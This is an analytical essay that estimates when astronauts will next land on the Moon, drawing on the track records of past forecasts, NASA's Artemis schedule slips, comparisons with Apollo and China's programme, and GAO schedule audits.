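In 2002, Richard Albright published the best-known review of Kahn and Wiener's list. Expert judges decided which of the 100 innovations had arrived by the end of the century, and rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both correct and on time. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications, and below 50% for every other field, including aerospace. Only a handful of the forecasts concern people in space, too few to give a reliable percentage for Moon bases.

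The RAND panel's record fits a difference between computing and spaceflight. Companies could sell each new generation of computers and use the income to develop the next one. A Moon base had only one possible customer, a government, and would bring in no money until it was finished, and perhaps not even then.

Gordon's own review of the RAND study seems more favorable. He lists 13 forecasts that were on target, among them oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation, and five big misses, including the Mars landing, which would be a success rate of 72%. But all 13 successes come from the panel on scientific breakthroughs, none from the space panel, and he calls his review cursory. He mentions neither the Apollo landing nor the two Moon bases. Bauman's short RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), also leaves out the bases, though it names outposts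 in space as one of the study's topics. Neither account mentions that the panel was more than 40 years too early about the bases.

*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) asked the contributors to another Delphi study, a forecast made in 1969, to review their predictions. They had been too optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Their optimism was evident after only eight years, well before the most distant dates they had forecast.

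Individual writers are harder to score because they mixed firm dates with loose description. In a 1964 essay about the world of 2014, Asimov correctly expected that only uncrewed ships would have reached Mars, but he also described people telephoning colonies on the Moon, which did not exist in 2014. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) contains a chart that puts a lunar landing around 1970, landings on the planets around 1980 and colonies on them around 2000. If the chart means landings by people, Clarke was right about the first and wrong about the other two. A score for either writer therefore depends heavily on which sentences the scorer counts as predictions.

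Luke Muehlhauser had this difficulty on a larger scale in 2019, when he reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He found that most old forecasts were too vague to judge or came without probabilities, and that existing evaluations were not enough to establish how accurately people forecast decades ahead, and he gave no overall success rate. His conclusion is a reason to distrust any single percentage for "experts", including Albright's and the 72% implied by Gordon's list.

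### How much the old failures count today

The four failed forecasts of a Moon base depended on one decision, so they are closer to one case than to four, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The Army, the RAND panel, the Space Task Group, and Kahn and Wiener all expected a base between 1966 and 2000, and none was built. After 1970, they were all wrong largely because the United States stopped paying for flights to the Moon and the Soviet Union never landed anyone. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later.

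Selection also distorts the record. People remember predictions by Armstrong or von Braun because the men were famous and their claims were bold, while a sceptic who expected no base in the 20th century was less interesting to publish. The RAND study is less affected, since Gordon and Helmer published the whole list before anyone knew the results. It therefore deserves more weight than a collection of quotations, even though only 18 people answered its last questionnaire on space.

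One could also argue for disregarding the whole record. The forecasters of the 1960s assumed that budgets would stay near their Apollo peak, which nobody assumes now, and companies have since developed partly reusable rockets with some of their own money. Specialists also seem more cautious now. In *Survey of industry experts on challenges of lunar ISRU by 2040*, a Delphi survey about producing lunar resources, the panel agreed that Artemis would miss its 2024 landing date by at least two years. The panel was right, as the landing is now planned for 2028.

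Even at lower cost, Moon missions still depend on one customer. NASA has contracts for the vehicles for the landing planned for 2028 and is paying for them, as it did for the 1969 landing. The outpost planned for 2032 has less backing than that, but more than the bases forecast in 1964. NASA has ordered some of the early equipment, but future Congresses must provide most of the money. Giving the 2028 and 2032 dates the same chance of being met would repeat the RAND panel's mistake.

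## Government dates for a return to the Moon since 1989

The United States has started three programmes to return people to the Moon since 1989. President George H. W. Bush proposed the first that year, his son George W. Bush proposed the second in 2004, and Donald Trump's first administration began the third, Artemis. The first two ended without a landing. They are the closest comparison for NASA's current date of 2028, because NASA had the same goal and also depended on Congress for money.

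### The two programmes that ended

Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative on 20 July 1989, the 20th anniversary of the Apollo 11 landing. NASA would build a space station in the 1990s, return to the Moon "for the new century" and later go to Mars. He named no year and said he was "not proposing a 10-year plan like Apollo" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). He left the cost and timetable to a council under his vice president, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Urges Moon Base, Trip to Mars* noted that he offered few details. Six days after the speech, NASA's leaders gave their staff dates of 1995 to 2000 for a working station and 2001 to 2010 for a lunar outpost.

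NASA's *90-Day Study on Human Exploration of the Moon and Mars* (1989) described how rockets might carry crews and cargo to the space station, where astronauts would assemble and fuel the vehicles for the Moon. The lunar outpost needed a rocket that could lift about 60 tonnes, while the Space Shuttle could lift 17.3 tonnes. The date of a return to the Moon therefore depended on a station and a rocket that NASA had not built.

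According to its cover note, the study contained no estimate of total cost. But *Space Exploration Initiative (SEI)*, by NASA's former chief historian, Dick, puts the agency's long-term estimate at about $500 billion over 20 to 30 years. Congress was hostile, mainly because of that figure. In December 1990 a committee under Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, recommended that human exploration "go as you pay", which meant the date would depend on each year's budget. President Clinton's space policy of 1996 then took human exploration off the national agenda.

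On 14 January 2004, a year after the Shuttle Columbia broke up and killed its crew, George W. Bush told NASA to finish the International Space Station, retire the Shuttle and return to the Moon by 2020. That July the White House wrote, in the American Presidency Project's *Fact Sheet* (2004), that there "should be no doubt that NASA can set lofty goals and meet them".

NASA called the resulting programme Constellation. Its engineers compared hundreds of combinations of rocket parts, according to SpaceRef. *Summary and Recommendations*, the last chapter of NASA's 2005 study, describes first missions in which all four astronauts would go down to the surface and live in the lander for up to a week. Michael Griffin, then NASA's head, expected the first landing in 2018, two years before the president's deadline.

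In 2009 President Obama asked a second committee under Augustine to review the programme. The committee reported in October that, on the budget NASA could expect, the heavy rocket would not be ready until the late 2020s, and there would be no money to develop the lander and surface equipment until well into the 2030s, if ever. It estimated that with about $3 billion more a year, NASA would land in the mid-2020s, still years after the deadline.

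Obama proposed to cancel Constellation in his budget of 1 February 2010, saying it was over budget, behind schedule and short of new ideas. Congress agreed to end the lunar programme but kept the Orion capsule and ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. Obama set a new goal of visiting an asteroid by 2025, and for the next seven years the United States had no official date for a Moon landing.

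### The Artemis dates

On 11 December 2017 President Trump ordered a return to the Moon without naming a year, and NASA then worked towards 2028. On 26 March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that 2028 was too late and told the agency to land within five years. He pointed to China, which had just landed a probe on the far side of the Moon.

| Day | Landing date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1989 | "For the new century" | An opportunity to resume exploration after Apollo |
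| 14 January 2004 | By 2020 | A new purpose for NASA after the loss of Columbia |
| 1 February 2010 | None | Constellation over budget and behind schedule |
| 26 March 2019 | 2024 | Competition with China; 2028 too slow |
| 9 November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest | A lawsuit over the lander contract, too little money from Congress, the pandemic, and a 2024 target with no technical basis |
| 9 January 2024 | September 2026 | Damage to Orion's heat shield, faults in its electronics, and more time for the lander and spacesuits |
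| 5 December 2024 | Mid-2027 | Further work on the heat shield and on Orion's life support |
| 18 December 2025 | By 2028 | The president's order on American leadership in space |
| 27 February 2026 | Early 2028 if possible, on Artemis IV | Too large a step between missions, and too few flights |

Bill Nelson, who ran NASA under President Biden, gave most of the reasons in the 2021 row. NASA's earlier plan supports his claim that his predecessor's target was unrealistic, though any new administrator could easily make that claim. The agency had been aiming for 2028 before Pence intervened, and seven and a half years later it is aiming for 2028 again.

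Outsiders sometimes predicted a change of date before NASA announced it. On 30 November 2023, GAO's *NASA Artemis Programs* (2023) called a landing in 2025 unlikely, and NASA gave up that date 40 days later. In September 2025, according to The Space Review, NASA's safety advisers warned that the lander could be "years late" for a 2027 landing, and NASA gave up that date in the winter.

### The redesign of February 2026

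Until February 2026, NASA planned to send a crew around the Moon on Artemis II and land one on Artemis III. On 27 February, NASA (2026) moved the first landing to Artemis IV and made Artemis III a 2027 test in low Earth orbit. Orion would dock there with the SpaceX lander, the Blue Origin lander or both. The astronauts would check life support, communications and propulsion in the joined spacecraft, and NASA hoped to test the new spacesuits.

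Part of the motive was practical. The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) explains that neither lander could have been ready to land a crew in 2027, so a flight that year had to do something other than land. Isaacman suggested that Artemis III might otherwise not have flown until 2029.

The other motive was safety. Two days earlier the advisory panel had published its annual report, which jatan.space quotes. The panel objected that Artemis III would have to do too many things for the first time, including refuelling the lander in space, using the new suits and docking in lunar orbit. Apollo had spread such steps over several missions, and Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit four months before Apollo 11.

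Isaacman also blamed the long gaps between launches. Artemis II had the same kind of hydrogen leaks and helium trouble on the launch pad as Artemis I more than three years earlier, and he thought teams that launch so rarely forget what they have learned. NASA therefore dropped a planned upgrade of the rocket's upper stage, to build the same version repeatedly and launch about every ten months. NASA still needs a new upper stage, because the company that makes the present one has stopped production. The Space Review expected the replacement to be an existing stage called Centaur, which engineers would have about two years to adapt for a crewed flight in early 2028.

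In *When will we get back to the Moon?* (Ryan, 2026), Katarina Miljkovic, a planetary scientist at Curtin University in Australia, said that the delay and the change of plan would make Artemis more successful when it flies. She is probably right about the landing, since a crew would find a faulty docking system close to Earth. The effect on the date is less clear, because NASA has removed some difficult steps from the landing mission but added a flight that has to succeed first.

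Reporters disagreed about which date the redesign replaced. Scientific American wrote that NASA had given up a 2027 landing, while CBS News (2026) wrote that Artemis III had been due to land in 2028. NASA's last detailed schedule gave mid-2027, but by then few people relied on it. *SpaceX Starship timeline delays astronaut moon landing for NASA's Artemis 3 mission* described an internal SpaceX document that put the first crewed landing attempt in September 2028 at the earliest. The redesign delayed the landing by at least half a year relative to NASA's schedule, but not relative to SpaceX's.

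### Artemis III since the redesign

At the February briefing, NASA's leaders said they wanted to fly Artemis III by mid-2027, in time for both landing attempts in 2028 (transcript in Rev's *Artemis Update*). By the end of April, the test had slipped to late 2027 (*Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*, 2026). On 29 April a reporter asked Trump whether the landing would happen during his term, and he answered, "We have a shot at it."

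NASA was again giving mid-2027 as the date for Artemis III before it named the crew in June. In July it said the mission was on schedule, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *NASA Says Artemis III Mission on Schedule as Blue Origin Repairs Launchpad* (2026).

In a letter to all NASA staff on 20 September, Isaacman then described managers pressing suppliers for late valves and actuators, and NASA teams helping Blue Origin to rebuild its launch pad (Cowing, 2026, *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*). Covering the same letter for the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Artemis III отстаёт на 90 дней* ("Artemis III is 90 days behind") that the mission was about three months late and would launch in summer 2027 at the earliest. If the delays continued, NASA would have only one chance to land in 2028, at the end of the year.

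A month later, officials said Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Both reports can be right, because August is in summer and roughly mid-year. The date officials called on track already includes the delay.

To land twice by the end of 2028, on Artemis IV and Artemis V, with ten months between launches, NASA would have to fly Artemis III by the end of April 2027. If Artemis III flies in August 2027, the same interval puts Artemis IV in June 2028 and Artemis V in April 2029. For only the first landing to happen by the end of 2028, Artemis III could launch as late as February 2028. But NASA has never launched the Space Launch System twice within ten months. An August 2027 launch would come 16 months after Artemis II, which flew in April 2026, and another 16-month interval would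 put Artemis IV in December 2028.

### Mission names and events

Between December 2024 and December 2026, NASA moved its planned Moon landing from mid-2027 to 2028. Artemis III is still scheduled for mid-2027, but it no longer includes the landing, so its date alone doesn't show the delay.

NASA has not brought the second landing forward. The old plan scheduled it for 2028 on Artemis IV, and the new plan schedules it for late 2028 on Artemis V. Artemis V's date moved up from 2030, but the mission was the third landing in the old plan and is now the second.

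### The slip rate

Between March 2019 and December 2026, a period of 7.7 years, the landing date moved back four years, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2028. The slip rate was 4 divided by 7.7, or about 0.52, so the date moved back about half a year for every year that NASA worked. The landing was 5.8 years away at the start and is 2.1 years away now, only 3.7 years closer.

If that continues, the remaining 2.1 years will take longer than 2.1 years. Write *r* for the years that remain until the announced date and *s* for the slip rate. While the *r* years pass, the date moves back by *s* × *r*. While that extra time passes, the date moves back by *s* × *s* × *r*, and so on. The pieces add up to

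*r* / (1 − *s*)

With *r* at 2.07 and *s* at 0.52, the wait is 4.3 years, and the landing comes in about spring 2031.

This result depends heavily on the starting date. Each row below ends in December 2026, with a landing date of the end of 2028.

| Start | Landing date at the time | Slip since then | *s* | Projected landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | End of 2020 | 8 years in 22.9 | 0.35 | Early 2030 |
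| Early March 2019, before Pence's speech | End of 2028 | None in 7.7 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Late March 2019 | End of 2024 | 4 years in 7.7 | 0.52 | Spring 2031 |
| November 2021 | End of 2025 | 3 years in 5.1 | 0.59 | Around the start of 2032 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 | 2.25 years in 2.9 | 0.77 | Early 2036 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 | 1.5 years in 2 | 0.75 | Early 2035 |

The projection moves by more than two years depending on which of two starting points, three weeks apart in March 2019, is used. The landing date has slipped four years from Pence's target but not at all from NASA's plan. Part of the 0.52 therefore reflects how unrealistic the 2024 target was, mostly not how fast NASA's engineers fall behind. The first row has a different weakness, because it covers years when nobody was working towards a landing.

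The choice of end point matters as much. NASA would still like to land in early 2028. If the current target is taken as the end of March 2028, the rate since Pence's speech falls to 0.42 and the projected landing moves to spring 2029. The same change moves the projection in the last row from 2035 to the start of 2029. Over a two-year window, a few months' difference in how "2028" is read changes the projected date by six years, so the last two rows deserve little weight.

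In November 2021, when NASA's date was 2025, the formula would have projected a landing in mid-2028, counting from Pence's speech. In December 2024, when NASA's date was mid-2027, it would have projected mid-2029 from the same starting point. Both projections were later than NASA's dates, which was the right direction, but the formula's projection has since slipped to 2031.

As *s* approaches 1, the projected wait grows without limit. At 0.9, a landing scheduled for two years away would take about 20. At 1, the date slips a year every year and the landing never happens. Above 1, the formula gives a negative number, which is meaningless as a date, but the rate still shows that the project needs more money or a smaller goal. If the second Augustine committee's "well into the 2030s" means 2035, Constellation's landing had slipped 15 years in less than six, a rate of more than 2.

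Projects that finish must eventually stop slipping, but the formula doesn't account for this and can be far off, as it would have been for Artemis II. In April 2023 NASA planned to fly the mission in late 2024, and by December 2024 the date was April 2026. The rate over those 20 months was about 0.8, so the formula would have put the flight in about 2033, but Artemis II flew in April 2026.

The date for Artemis II held because the rocket and capsule had already flown once, and by the end of 2024 NASA understood the heat shield, the largest remaining problem. After that, only smaller faults were likely to delay the flight. The leaks and helium fault of early 2026 delayed it by about two months, but NASA had hoped to launch in February, so they did not push the mission past April. Engineers find most unexpected work while building and testing something for the first time. Neither crewed lander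 has reached the stage Artemis II had reached in late 2024, so the landing date can still change a good deal, and a constant rate is a more reasonable assumption for it than for Artemis II.

### Delay and cancellation

The formula assumes that NASA keeps working until somebody lands. Of the three American Moon programmes since 1989, two ended before anyone landed and the third is still running. NASA also studied cheaper ways back to the Moon in 1993 and 1996, but neither study became a programme, so counting them as failures would make the record look worse than it is.

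Congress would not pay for the first of the two programmes, and the second had a budget too small for its goal. A new president then dropped each one. Neither ended because a rocket failed or an engineer found the mission impossible. The slip rate would have given little warning in 1989, because there was no official landing year to measure it from, but the budget gave a clear warning.

Artemis has done better politically than Constellation. It survived the change from Trump to Biden in 2021 and the change back in 2025. It has also flown a crew around the Moon, which Constellation never did. The Orion capsule that carried that crew began as part of Constellation, so not all of Constellation's money was wasted.

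NASA's budget is still a weak point. According to GAO, the agency lost about 4,000 of its own staff in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, and the president's request for 2027 would cut NASA's funding by more than 20%. Congress largely ignored a similar request the year before. Isaacman's redesign relies on NASA doing more of the work itself, and he wants to hire again, which will be difficult if Congress approves the cuts.

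Delay makes cancellation more likely because it gives more presidents and Congresses the chance to cancel the program. A landing at the end of 2028 would come weeks before Trump's term ends, but one in spring 2031 would need the support of the next president and at least two more Congresses.

Other governments' dates for putting people on the Moon have passed with less notice, usually because there was no funded programme to cancel. The European Space Agency's Aurora plan of the early 2000s included a crewed mission to the Moon in 2024. In 2007 Anatoly Perminov, then head of Russia's space agency, said his country would be ready to send people to the Moon by 2025 and would build a base there between 2027 and 2032. Neither Europe nor Russia has built a crewed lander.

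Officials at India's space agency spoke in 2006 of landing an Indian on the Moon by 2020, and the government's date is now 2040. The date slipped 20 years in 17 years, or about 1.2 years per year. By the official dates, India's first crewed landing is further off than it was in 2006, although the country has since landed a robotic probe near the lunar south pole and is preparing to fly its own astronauts in Earth orbit.

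## How Apollo and China's space programme did against their dates

Apollo and China's space programme have come much closer to their dates than the American attempts to return to the Moon. NASA landed people there within the deadline President Kennedy had set eight years earlier. China has put astronauts in orbit, built a space station and brought back lunar samples, each within three years of an early official date. A forecaster who added five years to every announced date would have been wrong about all of these.

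### Apollo's deadline and its working dates

On 25 May 1961, Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out", as quoted in Air & Space. American astronauts had spent 15 minutes in space by then. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

NASA had been aiming for an earlier date. In April 1961, Vice President Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* named 1966 or 1967 as a possible time for a landing. Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey* says NASA thought 1967 was feasible if it got the money. James Webb, who ran the agency, suggested that Kennedy instead promise a landing by the end of the decade. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, this gave NASA two more years to solve any problems.

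Apollo met Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline in July 1969, with about five months to spare. In October 1962 NASA was working towards a landing in late 1967. In a letter to Kennedy that month, NASA's administrator, James Webb, put the chance of meeting target dates set so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty", but called the odds of a landing within the decade "excellent" (NASA, 1962). He explained that NASA scheduled the work against a deliberately difficult date to keep up the pace.

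The outlook was worse a year later, when George Mueller, the new head of crewed flight, calculated that at its current pace NASA might not land on the Moon until 1971, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. He made up the time by cutting tests. NASA had planned to test its rockets piece by piece and to fly the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, six times without a crew. Mueller had all the parts tested together and cut the six flights to three. In the end NASA flew two without a crew and put astronauts on the third.

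By the end of 1966 the landing had slipped to late 1968. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed the crew of Apollo 1, and the first crewed flight, due the next month, took off 20 months late. NASA puts the overall delay at more than a year. The landing came only about eight months after the late-1968 date, probably because some of the repairs overlapped with work on the lunar module (the crewed lander), which was late anyway. In 1968 NASA postponed the module's first crewed flight and considered adding a flight around the Moon before the landing, as Time reported. It flew that mission, Apollo 8, in December without a lander.

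Apollo therefore kept its public date and missed its working date by about a year and a half. From October 1962, the landing slipped 1.55 years over 6.7 years, a slip rate of 0.23. The rate for Artemis since Pence's speech is 0.52, more than twice as high. If Kennedy had announced NASA's 1967 target, people would now cite Apollo as an example of a late space project. The present plan leaves about eight months between the landing NASA hopes for and the president's deadline, a much smaller margin than Apollo had.

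### What Apollo had to spend

NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at $5.9 billion, about 4.4% of federal spending and worth around $60 billion today. The agency now receives about $25 billion a year, roughly a third of 1% of federal spending. Some 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its height, most of them for contractors. NASA employed about 36,000 then and has about 14,000 employees now, after the departures of 2025. Apollo also held the government's highest priority rating, which gave it first claim on materials.

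Even so, Apollo's funding was never secure. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the landings, Congress cut NASA's request by more than 10% in 1963. The following spring, Webb told Congress that a landing within the decade was possible if everything went well, but he would no longer say he was confident of it.

More money might not have brought the Apollo landing forward by much. In 1962 NASA estimated that an extra $427 million would bring it forward by six months. With hindsight, however, NASA concludes that no increase would probably have made the lunar module ready before the summer of 1969, because its designers had technical problems that money could not solve. Artemis has a smaller budget, but SpaceX and Blue Origin are paying part of the cost of its landers. It also has less to invent, because Orion and its rocket have already carried a crew around the Moon. Whether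 Artemis can manage on less money depends mostly on the landers, and Apollo was also held up by its lander.

### China's stated and actual dates

China approved its crewed programme in September 1992, planning to build a crewed capsule, then small laboratories in orbit, then a station. Earlier that year, *China's Manned Space Program Seen as Bid to Shore Up Image*, in The Christian Science Monitor, had reported a plan to put a person in space in 2000. *Chinese man on the Moon far off* (Zhao, 2005) recounts that the robotic lunar programme got its schedule in February 2004, which called for a lander by 2010 and the return of samples by 2020.

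The table compares an early official date for each event with what happened. Where officials gave several dates, it uses a demanding one. Slips are measured from the end of the stated period, which for "around 2007" is 31 December 2007.

| Event | Stated date | Year stated | Actual date | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crewed flight | 2000 | 1992 | October 2003 | 33 |
| First spacewalk | Around 2007 | 2005 | September 2008 | 9 |
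| Tiangong-1, a small laboratory | Late 2010 | 2009 | September 2011 | 9 |
| Tianhe, the station's core module | 2018 | 2014 | April 2021 | 28 |
| Wentian, the second module | 2020 | 2014 | July 2022 | 19 |
| Station complete, with a third module | Around 2020 | 2010 | October 2022 | 22 |
| Chang'e-1, lunar orbiter | December 2006 | 2004 | October 2007 | 10 |
| Chang'e-3, first lunar lander | By 2010 | 2004 | December 2013 | 35 |
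| Chang'e-4, far-side lander | Around 2018 | 2016 | December 2018 | 0 |
| Chang'e-5, sample return | End of 2017 | 2016 | November 2020 | 35 |

The mean slip is 20 months and the largest 35. Chang'e-2 and Chang'e-6 are missing because they began as spares for earlier missions.

China does better against other official dates. In 1999 Chinese officials expected the first crewed flight between 2003 and 2005, as Furniss reported in Flight International, and it took place in 2003. The 2004 schedule gave 2020 as the latest year for returning lunar samples, and Chang'e-5 brought them back two weeks before that year ended. In 2014 China planned to launch the third station module in 2022, and did. With these three dates, the mean slip falls to 11 months. But a forecaster in early 2017 would have used the newest date for Chang'e-5, the end of that year, and been three years out.

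Much of the delay came from one launch failure. In July 2017 the Long March 5, China's largest rocket, failed on its second flight because of a faulty turbopump in a first-stage engine. Chang'e-5 was due to fly on the next Long March 5 that November. Tian Yulong of the China National Space Administration confirmed in September that the mission would be late, SpaceNews reported. Engineers redesigned the engine, but the rocket did not fly again until December 2019. The core module had to wait too, because it needed a variant of the same rocket.

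China then recovered some of the time. The 2014 plan spread the three station modules over four years, and China launched them all within 18 months. Chang'e-4 flew on an older rocket and launched on schedule. The State Council Information Office's *China's Space Activities in 2016* (2016) set a deadline of 2020 for the first Mars probe, which left on a Long March 5 in July 2020. If it had missed that summer's launch window, it would have had to wait until 2022 for the planets to line up again.

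The table leaves out the most relevant miss. *China says manned space station possible around 2020* (2010) reported that, according to state media, China planned a crewed mission to the Moon for around 2020. The date is now the end of 2029, so it has slipped nine years in 16, a rate of 0.56, which is slightly worse than that of Artemis. Including it would raise the mean to 28 months. The case for excluding it is that China had not yet approved a landing or begun building the hardware. In 2005 Luan Enjie, who ran the lunar programme, joked that astronauts sent on the rockets of the day would not be able to return.

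CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave a more favourable assessment. It judged China on track to achieve the goals of its January 2022 space strategy by 2027, except for those on space debris. CSET noted whether China had achieved a goal or made progress towards it, so a project could be years late and still count in China's favour.

### Why the dates held as well as they did

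China's government has backed the same plan since 1992, while changes of president helped to end two American Moon programmes. The US House Science Committee calls space an essential part of China's central planning. Kevin Pollpeter of CNA, an American research organisation, told Payload that Chinese funding is "a bit of a black box", but that officials would not have won approval for a Moon landing they thought they could not afford. Steady support better explains why China finished these projects than when it finished them. The government kept paying for Chang'e-5 through a three-year delay.

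How far ahead China announced a date makes a clearer difference. The five dates in the table announced four or more years ahead slipped by 27 months on average. The five announced at shorter notice slipped by 13, or by seven if Chang'e-5 is excluded. By December 2000, state media were pointing to a crewed flight by 2005, and *Shenzhou-2 Delayed Until 2001* (Long, 2000) noted that a government white paper had just allowed until 2010. Both were fairly safe promises because the Shenzhou capsule had already had its first uncrewed test a year earlier.

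The target dates were also wide. Chinese officials often say "around" or "by" a year, and Kennedy named only a decade. A wide window protects a programme against missing its date, as Webb's two-year margin did. But the table already counts slips from the end of each window, and the mean slip is still 20 months.

Secrecy makes China's space programme look more punctual while a delay is under way. When Tiangong-1 slipped a year, Qi Faren, a designer in the programme, cited only "technical reasons", according to *China's space station plan delayed for 'technical reasons'* (2010). In June 2019, a month before the Long March 5 was due to fly again, outsiders noticed that the ships that carry its parts had not left port and worked out that the rocket was late. Officials gave no update, and *China's Moon, Mars and Space Station Missions May be Facing Delays* reported that the authorities discouraged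 online discussion.

The latest missed date was for Chang'e-7, a probe bound for the lunar south pole, which was on the pad for a launch on 24 August 2026. Before the government had made a statement, *Chang’e 7 Moon Mission Delayed by One Month* (Jack C., 2026) reported that Chinese officials had told foreign partners on 23 August to expect a delay of about a month because of the weather. The same day, the China Manned Space Agency ruled out a launch in the 2026 window, according to *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year* (2026). The mission is now due in 2027. The probe needs long periods of sunlight at the pole, and *What Delayed China’s Moon Mission?* (David, 2026) cites an estimate of only about 100 suitable days a year.

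Late launches eventually become public, so secrecy does little to make the slips in the table look smaller, but it does make the current landing date harder to judge. Officials have not moved that date since 2023, but the first flight of the Long March 10A, once planned for 2026, is now due in 2027, according to *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'*. GAO would report such a slip at NASA and ask how it affected the landing.

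China also reuses proven designs. Engineers based Shenzhou on Russia's Soyuz and its rocket on an existing satellite launcher. Chang'e-1 used a proven satellite design and a proven rocket, partly because the whole project had only 1.4 billion yuan, about $170 million. The first Shenzhou crew still flew 33 months after the date given in 1992, but Chang'e-1 was less than a year late and Chang'e-4, built as a spare for Chang'e-3, was on time. By contrast, the new engines of the Long March 5 delayed the programme by years. *Astronauts set for first space walk in 2008* (Zhao, 2006) reported that officials moved the spacewalk from 2007 to 2008 partly to allow more time for work on the spacesuits.

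### How much of this applies to a crewed landing

China's government supports the Moon landing as it supported its earlier missions. It has approved the landing, and nothing suggests its leaders want to drop it, so cancellation is a smaller risk than for Artemis.

The other advantages are weaker. China announced the landing more than six years ahead, before it had flown the rocket, the capsule or the lander. The date therefore belongs with the five long-range ones, and a slip of 27 months would move the landing from the end of 2029 to spring 2032. That figure is a rough guide, because two of the five dates were for station modules delayed by the same accident. The timetable also has little slack. China has scheduled a major test in each of the next three years, and a failure in any of them would probably push the landing past the end of 2029.

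Most of the hardware is new as well. China has never built a lander for people, and Lanyue, at about 26 tonnes, is roughly three times as heavy as the whole Chang'e-5 spacecraft. The crew will need life support on the surface and an engine to lift them off it. No Chinese astronaut has travelled beyond low Earth orbit. Apollo also had to develop a new lander, the lunar module, and NASA had more money for it than any space agency has had since.

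China has practised parts of the journey with robots. Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 each landed, lifted off with samples, docked in lunar orbit and sent a capsule back to Earth. The capsule slowed by skipping off the atmosphere, a technique useful for crews returning from the Moon. eoPortal's *Chang'e-5 (China's Lunar Sample Return Mission) / CE-5* notes that observers connect the complicated flight plan with China's crewed ambitions. David reports that Wang Xiang told Chinese television the programme tries out lunar tasks near Earth where it can and flies missions without a crew first. These precautions make a basic fault on the crewed flight less likely, but they also add launches that have to succeed before it.

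### Whether two successes make a reference class

Apollo and the Chinese programme show that large space projects do not always miss their public dates by many years. But they are weak evidence of how often such dates hold, because people cite them precisely for having succeeded, and a sample chosen that way would show a 100% success rate whatever the real odds were.

Studying only the successes also makes their causes harder to identify. Suppose 20 governments start ambitious space programmes, 17 of them with strong political support. Five programmes finish on time, all of them well supported, and the rest are late or cancelled. The success rate among well-supported programmes is then 5 in 17, or 29%, but a forecaster who studies only the five successes might conclude that strong support ensures success.

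The Soviet Union was a one-party state with central planning and long experience in space, much like China today, but it missed its date for a crewed Moon landing. In August 1964 its leaders ordered a landing in 1967 or 1968. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, and the government cancelled it in 1974. This failure counts against crediting China's record to stable one-party government, though the comparison isn't exact, because rival Soviet design bureaus competed for a budget much smaller than Apollo's.

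Four government programmes to land people on the Moon have ended: Apollo, the Soviet effort, the 1989 initiative and Constellation. Only Apollo landed anyone, so the success rate is one in four, or one in three without the 1989 initiative, which Congress never properly funded. China's ten dated events are a better guide for forecasting than its reputation for punctuality because they include the dates it missed, but none was a crewed flight to the Moon.

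## What auditors and schedule studies have measured

NASA's auditors track schedules for whole groups of projects, including those that finished on time, so their figures, unlike a comparison built on Apollo, don't depend on which programmes became famous. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has reviewed NASA's large projects 18 times since 2009, and NASA's inspector general examines single programmes in more detail. Both offices have also estimated dates for parts of the planned Moon landing by comparing its hardware with earlier projects.

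### How GAO counts a delay

NASA sets a project's baseline date at a review called key decision point C, which comes after years of studies and preliminary design. GAO measures the project's delay as the difference between that date and NASA's latest date for the same milestone, usually the launch. NASA must tell Congress when a delay is likely to reach six months. If development costs rise more than 30% above the baseline, Congress has to reauthorise the project and NASA sets a new baseline, but GAO still measures the total delay from the original one.

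In July 2026 GAO counted 18 projects in development, with a combined delay of 14 years. Only two had slipped in the past year, the supersonic aircraft and the radar satellite built with India, by one month each. The probe that maps the edge of the solar system launched three months early, so the delay across the 18 projects fell by one month. The combined delay was still 11 months longer than in the 2025 review, because two projects that had finished a total of 12 months ahead of their baselines were no longer on the list.

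The total should soon fall without anybody having worked faster, so that change will be equally uninformative. Orion accounts for three of the 14 years, and the aircraft and the radar satellite for another 6.5. All three have now flown, so the next review won't include them. If the other projects don't slip, less than five years of delay will remain.

Those three projects account for about two thirds of the delay. The 14 years average out to about nine months per project, but the other 15 projects average less than four months. Adding nine months to every NASA baseline would overestimate the delay for most projects and greatly underestimate it for Orion.

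Costs show the same pattern. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office found that the costs of 72 NASA programmes had grown by 45% on average. The US National Research Council reported in 2010 that, in a group of 40 science missions, about a third accounted for roughly nine tenths of the cost growth. When growth is this uneven, the median is a safer guide to a typical project than the average.

### The delays missing from the total

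GAO reported little new delay that year partly because of when it collected its data. NASA was reviewing the dates of five of the six Artemis-related projects, so GAO had to use the last estimates it had received. SpaceX's lander was more than a year behind its original schedule for its main design review, its refuelling test and its uncrewed landing. These delays had not yet pushed the lander past its baseline date of February 2028, so it added nothing to the 14-year total.

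A baseline set late in a project can hide years of delay. In 2019 NASA hired Bechtel, an engineering company, to build a launch tower for a larger version of the Space Launch System, with final checks due by February 2023. When NASA suspended the work in February 2026, it expected delivery between March and July 2027, at least four years late. But NASA had set the tower's baseline more than two years after signing the contract, and the baseline date was later than July 2027. GAO's total therefore includes no delay for the tower.

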